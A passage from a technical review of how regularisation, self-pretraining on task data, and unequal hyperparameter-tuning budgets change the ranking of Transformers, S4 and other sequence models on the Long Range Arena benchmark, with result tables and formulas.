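The large change is convincing, but the exact order of the top models is not. Only the Transformer's two scores come from the same code. The left-hand scores for the other models come from the papers that introduced them or from follow-up work, which used settings chosen for those models. In the new runs, these models used the Transformer's optimiser, schedule and number of epochs. Miralles-González and colleagues say that MEGA's score may have fallen because they did not replicate its optimisation exactly.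 They also restricted MEGA to ordinary attention, reduced learning rates when a model did not converge, and cut short S5's training on Retrieval because they ran out of time. S5 lost 2.32 points on that task. If each model keeps the better of its two averages, MEGA is first with 86.25% and the Transformer second with 85.69%.

S4's gains and losses also nearly cancel in its average. It lost 3.60 points on ListOps but gained 4.19 on Text, where the masked-prediction loss brought it to 91.01%, so SSMs can benefit from regularisation too. *From Generalization Analysis to Optimization Designs for State Space Models* (2024) reports that an added penalty raised the test accuracy of S4 and its diagonal variant S4D on almost all the LRA tasks it tested. The paper gives the best test accuracy across several penalty strengths, which may slightly inflate the penalised results.

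### Regularised long convolutions

A similar reversal happened earlier with long convolutions. *Simple Hardware-Efficient Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling* (Fu, Epstein and colleagues, February 2023) replaced the SSM layers of S4 with convolution filters whose weights were learned freely. On Path-X, each filter has 16,384 weights. With randomly initialised filters, the model averaged 69.5%, against 86.1% for S4, so the state space structure would appear to be worth 16.6 points. Earlier attempts to learn filters directly had also fallen short of SSMs.

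Fu and colleagues plotted the filters after training on ListOps. S4's were smooth, while the free ones looked like noise. They then tried two operators that change a filter K before the layer applies it:

SMOOTH: K̄ₖ = (Kₖ₋ₚ + … + Kₖ₊ₚ) / (2p + 1)

SQUASH: K̄ₖ = sign(Kₖ) · max(|Kₖ| − λ, 0)

SMOOTH replaces each weight with the average of itself and its p neighbours on either side. SQUASH moves every weight towards zero by λ and sets any weight within λ of zero to zero. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of −0.04 becomes 0. SQUASH amounts to one step of reducing a penalty on the weights' absolute values. The resulting filter is sparse, and Fu and colleagues explain that sparseness across positions produces smoothness across frequencies.

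Training with SQUASH can still produce any filter by making the non-zero weights larger in magnitude by λ. The operator only changes which filters training tends to find, and small chance correlations no longer affect the learned filter.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free filters, random start | 53.4 | 64.4 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 85.0 | Chance | 69.5 |
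| With SMOOTH only | 59.8 | 68.7 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 86.1 | Chance | 71.8 |
| With SQUASH only | 60.3 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 86.1 |
| With both | 59.7 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 90.1 | Chance | 73.7 |
| With SQUASH, decaying start | 62.2 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 86.6 |
| S4 | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |

With SQUASH, the free filters match S4's average to the first decimal place. Fu and colleagues write that long convolutions lose 17.1 points on average without regularisation, but that figure comes from comparing the first row with the fifth, which also has different starting weights. With the same random start, the loss is 16.6 points. Almost half of that (7.8 points) comes from Path-X, where the average counts the failed model as 50%. Over the other five tasks the loss averages 10.5 points, still far more than the difference between S4 and most of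 its relatives on those tasks.

The choice of regulariser mattered as much as the decision to use one. SMOOTH, the more obvious remedy for a noisy filter, added only 2.3 points on its own, and combining it with SQUASH lowered the average by 12.4 points compared with SQUASH alone. If Fu and colleagues had stopped after trying SMOOTH, they would have had good reason to believe that long convolutions need the structure of an SSM. The plain version also had some regularisation, since it already used dropout on the filter weights for ListOps.

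*Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) built the same preferences for smoothness and locality into the Transformer's attention and narrowed its gap on LRA. This changed the architecture, whereas SQUASH left the range of possible filters unchanged.

### When a regulariser helps one model more

The Transformer, which has fewer built-in preferences, made large gains on LRA, but augmentation can also favour the model with more of them, as an experiment in the S4 paper shows. Gu and colleagues compared S4, which reads CIFAR-10 pictures pixel by pixel, with ResNet-18, a convolutional network designed for two-dimensional images. They trained both with and without mild augmentation (horizontal flips and random crops).

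| Model | Parameters | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 7.9 million | 91.12 | 93.16 | 2.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.0 million | 89.46 | 95.62 | 6.16 |

S4 leads ResNet-18 by 1.66 points without augmentation and trails it by 2.46 with augmentation. ResNet-18, which has the stronger image-specific structure, gained three times as much from augmentation as S4 did, although it already handles shifted pictures well. The S4 paper's abstract gives the model's result without augmentation, 91%, and describes it as on par with a larger ResNet. That is correct for training without augmentation, and the paper reports the result with augmentation in its main text. But most people who train image classifiers use augmentation, and for them ResNet-18 was the better model.

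In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about a fortieth of the amount usually recommended for that size. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. With the same architecture, replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones reduced the minimum to 3.841, and the best combination of measures reduced it to 3.805. Replacing the same share of tokens with a mask symbol helped less (3.910), and picking the prediction target uniformly at random from the next five tokens gave 4.016, no better than the baseline. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the training task helps only if it stays close to the evaluation task.

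Regularisation also affects how well a model handles sequences longer than those in its training data, an ability that researchers often attribute to architecture. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained Transformers with 400 million parameters on sequences of 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Weight decay, a standard regulariser, made these models overfit to the training length sooner. With it, performance on the longer sequences peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 steps and the best score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, was 55% higher.

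Dropout improved performance on longer sequences, but its position in the network mattered. Common implementations apply it before a normalisation step, which divides a vector by its typical magnitude. Dropout inflates that magnitude during training, so the next layer receives a weaker average signal than it does in use, when dropout is off. Vasylenko and colleagues removed this mismatch by applying dropout after the normalisation. Mamba2, a newer SSM, also benefited, so the effect is not limited to attention.

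### Whether the measures add information

A defender of the 2020 results could object, with some justification, that Miralles-González and colleagues gave the Transformer information that the benchmark was meant to withhold on three of the five tasks. On Pathfinder, the model received about 320,000 additional labelled drawings. On ListOps, shuffling the operands trains the model to treat their order as irrelevant, which it was supposed to learn without this help. On Image, shifts and rotations make sense only on a two-dimensional grid. Moving a picture down by one row moves each symbol 32 places along the sequence, so a model trained on both versions indirectly learns how wide the picture is.

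Tay and colleagues left augmentation out of LRA and did not allow added spatial information in the Image task, so the 85.69% should not be compared with the 2020 rows as if all the models had followed the same rules.

The objection explains much less of the Transformer's recovery. Masked prediction adds no outside information, because every hidden byte comes from the training inputs. On Text and Retrieval, where it was the only measure, the Transformer reached 90.33% and 90.80%, against 86.82% and 90.90% for the published S4. Amos and colleagues used no additional drawings, shuffled operands or altered pictures, and their pretrained Transformer averaged 84.86% over the five tasks, 0.83 points below the result with the disputed measures. Their method breaks a different LRA rule, against pretraining, but it shows that the Transformer can reach this level from the tasks' own inputs and labels.

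Miralles-González and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a limited number of examples, from the ability to combine information from distant positions, which LRA's designers wanted to measure. A low score after training from scratch could reflect a weakness in either. They recommend that benchmarks apply the same methods against overfitting to every model, so that the remaining differences in score better reflect long-range ability.

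LRA's original rules also favoured one form of prior knowledge. They let researchers build assumptions about the data into the network, as S4's designers did with its fading filters and special starting matrix, but not express them through the training examples. This is defensible when comparing architectures, but it favours designs whose assumptions happen to fit the tasks.

Data efficiency is still an advantage. MEGA and S4 reached 86.25% and 84.03% without task-specific augmentation, whereas the Transformer's augmentation required knowing that operands commute and which changes to a picture preserve its label. For recordings from an unfamiliar sensor, nobody may know which changes are harmless. Masked prediction could still be used there, but it would take extra computation. If it did not help, the from-scratch ranking would be the more useful guide to choosing a model.

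## Pretraining on the task's own data

Masked prediction can also come before training on the labels instead of alongside it. In self-pretraining, which uses no outside data, a model first learns to reconstruct missing parts of the task's own training inputs, then trains on their labels. Amos and colleagues used this method to argue that training from scratch greatly exaggerates the differences between architectures. Coser and colleagues repeated their experiments and investigated why self-pretraining works.

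### The procedure

The first stage ignores the labels. In every training sequence, the procedure picks random positions and hides the elements there. Amos and colleagues hid 50% of the pixels in the image tasks, 15% of the bytes in Text and Retrieval, and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. The network processes the incomplete sequence and outputs a guess for each hidden element. Coser and colleagues write the loss over a batch of sequences as

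L_pre = (1 / Σ_b |M_b|) · Σ_b Σ_{t ∈ M_b} ℓ(r_{b,t}, u_{b,t})

where M_b is the set of hidden positions in sequence b, u_{b,t} is the original element at position t, and r_{b,t} is the network's guess. L_pre is therefore the average error per hidden element. For symbols such as bytes, ℓ is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct symbol. For pixels treated as numbers, ℓ measures how far the guessed brightness is from the true one.

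The second stage replaces the output layer with a classifier and trains the whole network on the labels, starting from the first stage's weights.

As in joint training, reconstruction gives the model far more values to predict than there are labels. On Image, the model predicts about 23 million hidden pixels in one pass through the 45,000 training pictures.

Amos and colleagues also tried a causal version, in which the network predicts each element from the ones before it, as many language models do.

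Pretraining on a task's own data predates its use on LRA. Coser and colleagues trace it to 2021 work on images by El-Nouby and others. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested it on ten text classification datasets with two kinds of Transformer. It rivalled pretraining on a general corpus of books and Wikipedia articles while using roughly 10 to 500 times less data.

### Results with the original model sizes

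Amos and colleagues first pretrained Transformers of about the same size as those in the 2020 paper. The main change to the model was how it combined positions before classification. They copied the from-scratch baseline's scores from the 2020 paper instead of rerunning the baseline.

| Task | From scratch (2020) | Masked pretraining | Causal pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 59.75 | 59.15 |
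| Text | 64.27 | 89.27 | 88.81 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 88.64 | 90.38 |
| Image | 42.44 | 74.22 | 76.00 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 88.45 | 88.49 |
| Path-X | Chance | 87.73 | 88.05 |
| Average | 53.66 | 81.34 | 81.81 |

The average rises by about 28 points, but part of that gain comes from the weak old baseline, including its Retrieval run, which ended after about one pass through the data. On the five tasks other than Path-X, the 2020 Transformer averaged 54.39%, while a similar one that Coser and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 60.0%. The masked version in the table averages 80.07% on those five tasks, so pretraining adds about 20 points over the newer baseline, compared with about 26 over the copied scores.

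Pretraining the network to predict hidden symbols raised its later classification score on ListOps by 23 points. This is surprising because the operands in each expression are random digits, so the network can rarely infer a hidden digit from the others. It evidently learns something other than what the missing symbols are likely to be.

### Larger Transformers and S4

For a comparison with S4, Amos and colleagues gave the Transformer rotary encoding and made it larger on Retrieval and the image tasks.

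| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.90 | 61.49 | 59.60 | 61.25 |
| Text | 79.08 | 91.02 | 86.82 | 90.34 |
| Retrieval | 82.31 | 91.57 | 90.90 | 88.74 |
| Image | 75.04 | 86.04 | 88.65 | 89.36 |
| Pathfinder | 76.64 | 94.16 | 94.20 | 94.92 |
| Path-X | 84.72 | 92.98 | 96.35 | 96.94 |
| Average | 74.28 | 86.21 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

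(The six scores in the last column actually average 86.93%, which makes S4's gain 0.84 points instead of 0.66. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

After pretraining, the two models' averages are nearly tied, but the Transformer is ahead on the three tasks made of symbols or text, and S4 is ahead on the three made of pixels, by 3.3 points on Image and 4.0 on Path-X. The Transformer was handicapped on Path-X because, to save computation, Amos and colleagues split the sequence into blocks of 4,096 pixels and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours.

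Pretraining also improved S4 where its accuracy from scratch was lower, raising it from 67.82% to 87.11% on Path-X with 256×256 images (65,536 pixels). Amos and colleagues lacked the resources to run the Transformer at that length, so this result does not measure the gap between the two models, but it does show that training from scratch can underestimate an SSM as well.

### Compute, data and model size

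Pretraining takes extra computation, and training longer on the labels might have worked as well. To test this, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of epochs at 150 for Image and 30 for Text and varied the share used for pretraining.

| Model and task | No pretraining | 20% of epochs | 40% of epochs | 60% of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Image | 75.04 | 84.45 | 84.95 | 84.32 |
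| S4, Image | 87.83 | 87.15 | 87.72 | 87.63 |
| Transformer, Text | 79.08 | 90.20 | 90.56 | 90.65 |
| S4, Text | 87.51 | 89.50 | 89.10 | 88.87 |

With a fifth of the epochs moved to pretraining, the Transformer gained 9.4 points on Image and 11.1 on Text. S4's lead on Image shrank from 12.8 points to 2.7, and the Transformer overtook S4 on Text. Epochs are a fair measure of computation here, since Coser and colleagues measured 48 seconds for a pretraining epoch on Image and 56 seconds for an epoch of training on the labels. Extra computation therefore can't explain the result on these two tasks, but the check doesn't cover the other four.

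Amos and colleagues varied the amount of training data only for S4, which they trained on between 0.5% and 100% of the Image and Text training sets, with and without pretraining. Pretraining helped modestly with the full sets and more as the data shrank, reaching a relative gain of about 30%. The smallest subsets held 225 pictures and 125 reviews. The number of pretraining steps stayed the same at every size, so by a rough count the model went through the smallest subsets more than 2,000 times in pretraining and the full sets only 11 to 13 times. S4's gain in the main table is thus small partly because there were enough labelled examples. Because the experiment didn't include a Transformer, we can't tell how the gap between the architectures changes when data is scarce.

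Model size affects the gap more clearly. On Image, a pretrained Transformer with 100,000 parameters scored 74.43%, 9.0 points behind a pretrained S4 of the same size, while one with 10 million parameters scored 86.54%, 2.2 points behind. Pretraining improved both architectures at every size that Amos and colleagues tried.

### Speech Commands and other data

Speech Commands is an audio dataset of 35 spoken words, on which S4 had scored 96.08%. Its sequences are 16,000 samples long, about the same length as those of Path-X. Amos and colleagues tested versions of each model that read in both directions and causal versions that read only forwards.

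| Model | Both directions | Forwards only |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 86.93 | 84.55 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 91.49 | 86.13 |
| S4, from scratch | 96.08 | 93.60 |
| S4, pretrained | 96.52 | 95.09 |

Pretraining cuts S4's lead from 9.2 points to 5.0 in the two-directional version, but only from 9.1 to 9.0 in the causal version, where it helped both models about equally. The Transformer again used attention restricted to neighbouring blocks, which may account for some of its deficit. Even so, pretraining did not make the two architectures equal on this dataset.

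The effect of pretraining varied on other data. On colour CIFAR-10 pictures, read pixel by pixel, the Transformer's accuracy rose from 79.41% to 90.29%, and S4's lead shrank from 11.7 points to 1.4. On three tasks that estimate heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen from medical signals, both models were almost perfect without pretraining, and pretraining made the Transformer slightly worse. Its R² score for breathing rate (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.981 to 0.956.

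Coser and colleagues also tested self-pretraining on four small datasets of hand movements and heart signals. The Transformer's average accuracy over five random seeds rose from 92.1% to 95.1%.

### The replication

In May 2026, Coser and colleagues published a replication on the five tasks other than Path-X, using the smaller Transformer. It includes a freshly trained baseline, which the original did not.

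| Task | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 40.2 | 56 | 16 |
| Text | 65.3 | 89 | 24 |
| Retrieval | 77.6 | 88 | 11 |
| Image | 49.9 | 72 | 22 |
| Pathfinder | 67 | 85 | 18 |

The gains of 11 to 24 points are far larger than the differences of up to 3 points between the two groups' pretrained models, so the main finding is well supported.

The full recipe adds 200 epochs of pretraining to 100 epochs of training on the labels, which about triples the total training time. Coser and colleagues therefore tried shorter pretraining.

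| Pretraining epochs | ListOps | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 67 |
| 1 | 48 | 56 | 69 |
| 10 | 55 | 71 | 71 |
| 100 | 55 | 71 | 73 |
| 150 | 56 | 71 | 77 |
| 200 | 56 | 72 | 85 |

Ten epochs of pretraining bring nearly the whole gain on ListOps and Image and add about a tenth to the training time. On Pathfinder, accuracy rose only 6 points in the first 100 epochs and 12 in the next 100, and it was still climbing quickly when the experiment ended. A researcher who stopped at 100 epochs would have concluded that pretraining does little for Pathfinder.

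### Overfitting or failed optimisation

The researchers disagree about why the Transformer needs this pretraining. Miralles-González and colleagues blame overfitting to scarce data. Amos and colleagues similarly credit pretraining with better generalisation, because in most of their from-scratch runs training accuracy was almost perfect while validation accuracy had stopped improving. Coser and colleagues suspect that optimisation fails first, so that training on the labels does not find attention weights that fit even the training examples well.

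Training accuracy helps to separate the two explanations. Coser and colleagues measured it in networks of different depths. They also pretrained some networks on the wrong task, using Pathfinder drawings before training on Image, or Image data before training on Pathfinder. Each cell below gives training accuracy, then validation accuracy.

| Task and depth | From scratch | Pretrained on the same task | Pretrained on the other task |
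|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 1 layer | 69 / 48 | 93 / 60 | 84 / 56 |
| Image, 3 layers | 88 / 50 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 57 |
| Pathfinder, 1 layer | 67 / 67 | 77 / 70 | 85 / 68 |
| Pathfinder, 4 layers | 83 / 67 | 97 / 85 | 91 / 68 |

Pretraining raises training accuracy in every row, which we would not expect if its only effect were to reduce overfitting. The one-layer Pathfinder network is the clearest case. When trained from scratch, it scores 67% on both training and validation drawings, so it is failing to learn the task rather than overfitting.

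The deeper networks do overfit, however. Going from one layer to four on Pathfinder raises from-scratch training accuracy by 16 points but leaves validation accuracy unchanged. The last column also shows that easier optimisation does not fully explain the benefit of pretraining. After pretraining on Pathfinder drawings, the three-layer Image network fits its training pictures as well as the one pretrained on Image, but its validation accuracy is 15 points lower. On Pathfinder, pretraining on another task's pictures adds 8 points of training accuracy and only 1 of validation accuracy. Most of the improvement on new examples therefore depends on pretraining on the right kind of data.

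Pretraining on unrelated data can still help a larger model considerably. Amos and colleagues trained Pythia, a Transformer with 70 million parameters, on the LRA tasks, both from random weights and after pretraining on a large text corpus. On Image, where the inputs are pixels, the pretrained version scored 67.41% and the randomly initialised version scored 52.55%.

### Which weights carry the gain

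When Coser and colleagues froze the attention weights at their random starting values, the from-scratch scores on Retrieval, Text (65%) and ListOps (40%) did not change. On Image, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.5%. Only on Pathfinder did accuracy fall, from 67.2% to chance.

A randomly initialised attention layer gives nearly equal weight to every position, so its output is close to an average of the whole sequence. If a network trained on labels does as well with such a layer as with a learned one, it makes little use of attention. The low from-scratch scores on four of the five tasks therefore come from Transformers that barely use attention, their main mechanism.

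Coser and colleagues next pretrained networks, kept some of the weights, and reset the others to random values before training on the labels.

| Weights kept from pretraining | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Feed-forward, normalisation and input layers | 49.5 | 66.9 |
| Attention only | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Attention and input layers | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Attention, normalisation and input layers | 71.4 | 78.1 |
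| All | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Keeping the pretrained weights of the attention, input and normalisation layers preserves 97% of the gain on Image and about 61% on Pathfinder. If the feed-forward weights are kept instead of the attention weights, the gain disappears. The gain therefore depends on the attention weights, but keeping only those weights preserves little of it. Coser and colleagues explain that an attention pattern depends on the vectors entering the layer as well as on the layer's own weights, so resetting the input layer can disrupt the pattern, and the disruption grows with depth.

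One-layer networks avoid that complication. On Image, a one-layer network scored 48.6% when trained from scratch and 60.3% when it kept all its pretrained weights. Keeping only the weights that produce queries and keys gave 60.7%, and keeping only the other weights gave 50.2%. The pattern is the same on Pathfinder, but pretraining there adds only 3 points to a one-layer network, compared with 18 to a four-layer one. The one-layer test therefore covers only a small part of the effect on Pathfinder.

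### Learned proximity patterns

To find out what the attention weights learned in pretraining, Coser and colleagues built a small artificial task. A one-layer Transformer had to classify noisy two-dimensional paths of 100 points, with 100 labelled examples and 12,000 unlabelled ones for pretraining. Each position spread its attention almost evenly before pretraining but gave most weight to its neighbours afterwards. The pattern remained when the network received only the positional encodings, so it had learned to use absolute position to attend to nearby points. The researchers found similar patterns in one-layer networks pretrained on Image and Pathfinder.

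Reconstruction rewards this preference because neighbouring elements tend to be alike, and the best clue to a hidden pixel is usually the pixel beside it. Coser and colleagues show in a simplified model why labels may fail to do the same. Suppose position i gives position j an attention weight aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(αΔᵢⱼ), where the matrix Δ describes a pattern such as "favour nearby positions" and α is its strength. At α = 0 all weights are equal. The output at position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼXⱼ, where Xⱼ is the input at position j, and the classifier receives the average of the L outputs,

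(1/L) Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) Xⱼ

This average depends only on the total weight that each position receives. Suppose there are four positions, where the first two hold similar elements and so do the last two. With equal weights, every position gives 0.25 to each of the four. If each position instead gives 0.4 to its partner and 0.2 to each of the other three, including itself, every position still receives 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1. The classifier's input and the label loss therefore stay exactly the same, but the new pattern is better for reconstruction because each output is closer to the partner's value.

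In general, for patterns Δ whose columns sum to zero, the slopes of the two losses at α = 0 are

dL_label/dα = 0,  dL_pre/dα = −(1/L²) Σᵢⱼ Δ̄ᵢⱼCᵢⱼ

where Δ̄ is Δ with each row's mean subtracted and Cᵢⱼ measures how similar the elements at i and j are on average. When nearby elements are more alike than distant ones, the second slope is negative for a proximity pattern, so reconstruction training strengthens it. The label loss gives no push in either direction.

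The result covers one simple layer at the very start of training. A full Transformer has feed-forward layers between attention and the final average, so the label loss can depend on individual outputs as well as their sum. The 2020 Transformer also took its prediction from a classification token instead of an average. Coser and colleagues present the argument as one possible obstacle, which seems appropriately cautious.

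A missing preference for neighbours does not appear to be the whole problem, because building one in recovered only part of the gain from pretraining on Image. Coser and colleagues tried ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score, and FIRE, which learns the shape of the penalty. These raised the from-scratch score on Image from 50.1% to 56.4% and 59.4% respectively, still far below the 72.2% after pretraining. On Pathfinder, where the marked points can be far apart, each left the model at chance when it replaced the usual positional encoding. Zimerman and Wolf narrowed the gap on LRA by building both smoothness and locality into attention, so the choice of bias matters.

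The positional experiments are single runs, so their results should be treated with some caution. With rotary encoding, Coser and colleagues' pretrained model reached only 71% on Pathfinder, while Amos and colleagues' larger rotary model reached 94.16%. Pathfinder accuracy can rise late in pretraining, so a low score may come from a run that had not yet improved.

Which positions count as nearby also depends on the task. Amos and colleagues found that the filters S4 learned in pretraining on Text were more local than its standard starting filters. On Path-X, the filters had peaks that lined up with the image width of 128 pixels, which is the distance in the sequence between a pixel and the one directly below it. A fixed penalty on distance would suppress the connection between those two pixels.

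### How far both explanations hold

Attention can learn these tasks from labels alone, contrary to the strong form of the optimisation view. Miralles-González and colleagues trained a Transformer on Image and Pathfinder with more varied labelled pictures and no reconstruction. With sinusoidal encoding, the kind in Coser and colleagues' main experiments, it reached 85.52% on Image and 92.81% on Pathfinder, although it was a larger network.

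Overfitting also cannot explain every failure, because some networks never fit the training set. One is the one-layer Pathfinder model. Another, described by Amos and colleagues, is a Transformer on Path-X that was still below 52% training accuracy after two days on four GPUs. With one day of pretraining and one day of training on labels, it reached at least 78%. This was presumably the version without rotary encoding, since the rotary version learned Path-X from scratch.

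Poor optimisation and overfitting probably make each other worse. With few labelled examples, a network can lower its loss by memorising details through its feed-forward layers, so training does little to organise its attention. Augmentation makes memorising harder, and reconstruction trains attention directly. Both could lead to similar networks, which would explain why their averages on the same five tasks are less than a point apart. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring attention patterns in a network trained with augmentation alone. Poor optimisation also seems more visible in shallow networks and on the Pathfinder tasks, and overfitting in larger networks on Image.

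### Whether pretraining hides the architecture's merit

Tay and colleagues excluded pretraining from LRA partly because it is expensive and partly because mixing its benefits with those of a design "tends to obfuscate the true value of the architecture".

This objection is sound against pretraining on large outside corpora, because a gap between two models trained on different texts may come from the texts. Self-pretraining removes that problem, because every model learns from the same task data. The objection about compute is also weaker, given the equal-epoch results. In *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining*, Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully found that self-pretrained DNA models matched or beat models trained from scratch with identical compute, though they acknowledge that pretraining on the whole genome may still give better absolute results.

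The objection is still partly right. Pretraining lets a Transformer learn preferences that S4's designers built in, so it hides the advantage that a researcher studying built-in preferences wants to measure. The choice of pretraining objective can also favour one model. Masked prediction lowered S4's score on Retrieval by 2.2 points and raised the Transformer's by 9.3, and another masking rate or objective might have changed that difference.

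Amos and colleagues reply that random initialisation isn't neutral either, since it ignores the useful biases a model can learn from a pretraining objective. They think self-pretraining gives a more realistic estimate of performance. Their argument is convincing for anyone who intends to pretrain, as most developers of language, speech and vision models do. But S4's 12-point lead when trained from scratch is still the relevant comparison for someone with a small model and no time for a second training stage.

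## Hyperparameter tuning and unequal search effort

Every score discussed so far also depends on settings such as the learning rate, the width of the network and the dropout rate. Researchers can rarely calculate good values in advance, so they usually train a model with several combinations of settings, keep the one with the highest validation accuracy and report its result. Each combination is a trial, and the number of trials is the search budget. A group that runs more trials has more results to choose from, so it will usually report a higher score for the same architecture.

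### The expected best of n trials

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose researchers draw each trial's settings at random from a fixed range, and let V be the resulting validation accuracy. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n results are at most v. The trials are independent, so this happens with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n results fall below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v, which gives

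E[best of n] = Σᵥ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

A group that has finished N trials can use the observed fractions in place of the probabilities. It can then estimate the expected best result for every budget up to N trials without training more models.

Suppose model A's trial scores are spread evenly between 70% and 80%, and model B's between 50% and 85%. For an even spread from a to b, the expected best score in n trials is a + (b − a) · n/(n + 1).

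| Trials per model | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 67.5 | A by 7.5 |
| 4 | 78 | 78 | Tie |
| 19 | 79.5 | 83.25 | B by 3.75 |

The order reverses although neither architecture has changed. Unequal budgets widen the range of possible results further. B leads by 8.25 points if its designers run 19 trials and give A only one, while A leads by 12 if the trial counts are swapped.

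Searching a better-chosen range has a similar effect to running more trials. If B's designers know from experience which half of the range to avoid, so that their trials score between 67.5% and 85%, four trials give an expected best of 81.5%. Matching that over the original range would take nine trials.

Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of two models depended on the number of tuning trials. They ran 50 random trials each of a convolutional network and of logistic regression, a much simpler method, on a five-way sentiment task. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, and logistic regression's was 39.8%. But with fewer than about 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. It also trained in 1.6 seconds on a CPU, while the network took 39 seconds on a GPU, so comparing the two by number of trials understates logistic regression's advantage when time is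 limited.

Dodge and colleagues also retrained four models from a paper on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The number of random trials needed to match the published accuracy ranged from 2 for the simplest baseline to 20 for the paper's proposed model. With more trials, all four models scored well above their published results, and which model scored highest depended on the number of trials. These figures suggest that the baselines had received less tuning than the proposed model, but they also depend on the search ranges, which Dodge and colleagues had to choose because the paper gave none.

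*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate of the expected best of n trials is biased, with errors that tend to be negative, and derived an unbiased alternative. The error arises because the formula with observed fractions can count the same trial twice. If three trials gave 60%, 70% and 80%, it puts the expected best of two at 74.4%. Averaging the better result from each of the three pairs of different trials gives 76.7%. The bias matters most when n is close to the number of completed trials, but the expected best still rises with n.

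Some comparisons with unequal tuning budgets are still informative. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a model with a small budget beats one with a large budget, tuning the winner further won't overturn the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the architecture, the budget or both.

### Settings for S4 and the 2020 models

The first version of S4 used different settings on every LRA task, as did S5. Each cell below gives the learning rate, dropout rate and width (the number of features per layer).

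| Task | S4, first version | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 0.01 / 0 / 128 | 0.003 / 0 / 128 |
| Text | 0.001 / 0 / 64 | 0.004 / 0.1 / 256 |
| Retrieval | 0.002 / 0 / 256 | 0.002 / 0 / 128 |
| Image | 0.004 / 0.2 / 512 | 0.005 / 0.1 / 512 |
| Pathfinder | 0.004 / 0.1 / 256 | 0.005 / 0.05 / 192 |
| Path-X | 0.0005 / 0 / 256 | 0.002 / 0 / 128 |

S4's learning rate varies by a factor of 20 across the tasks, and its width by a factor of 8. Gu and colleagues also changed the type of normalisation for Image, and its position in the layer for Image and ListOps. They capped the starting learning rate for the SSM parameters at 0.001 to keep training stable. S5 also has a second learning rate, between 0.0006 and 0.001 depending on the task.

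The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), a simplified recurrent layer that roughly matches S4 on LRA, has the same widths as S5 on every task. Its developers kept most of S5's other settings but tuned the learning rate and the starting values of the recurrence. The LRU multiplies its state at each step by a set of numbers, whose magnitudes at the start of training were between 0.5 and 0.9 for Text and between 0.999 and 0.9999 for Path-X, where the model has to retain information over 16,384 steps.

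Tay and colleagues also varied the settings between tasks, with learning rates of 0.05 for Text, 0.5 for Retrieval and 0.01 for Image, but the eleven models largely shared the settings within each task. On Image, the 2020 rule picks the settings with the highest average accuracy across the models, so a model's score can't be higher than it would be at that model's own best settings. Models whose best settings are unusual lose the most accuracy. S4's score is close to its own best, so a table that lists S4 beneath the 2020 results compares a model at its preferred settings with eleven models at settings chosen for their average accuracy.

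The compromise was also not very good. *FNet* (2021), one of the first papers to follow the benchmark, introduces a model that replaces attention with a Fourier transform. It reports that the Long Range Arena paper left out several settings and that some of the others did not match the code repository. On Pathfinder, the repository's learning rate of 0.001 gave better results for all models than the paper's 0.01. On Image, one layer worked best for all models, although Tay and colleagues had recommended three. Because the same values suited every model, the benchmark paper's two choices probably did little to favour one 2020 model over another, but they did lower the scores that later papers copied.

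In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues tuned the baselines more individually on the Speech Commands recordings. They tried eight settings for the Transformer, combining two depths (2 and 4 layers), two dropout rates (0 and 0.1) and two learning rates (0.001 and 0.0005). They ran this sweep only on data converted into short lists of frequency features, because the Transformer ran out of memory on the raw recordings. They tried the same eight settings for Performer on the converted data, but only one setting on the raw recordings.

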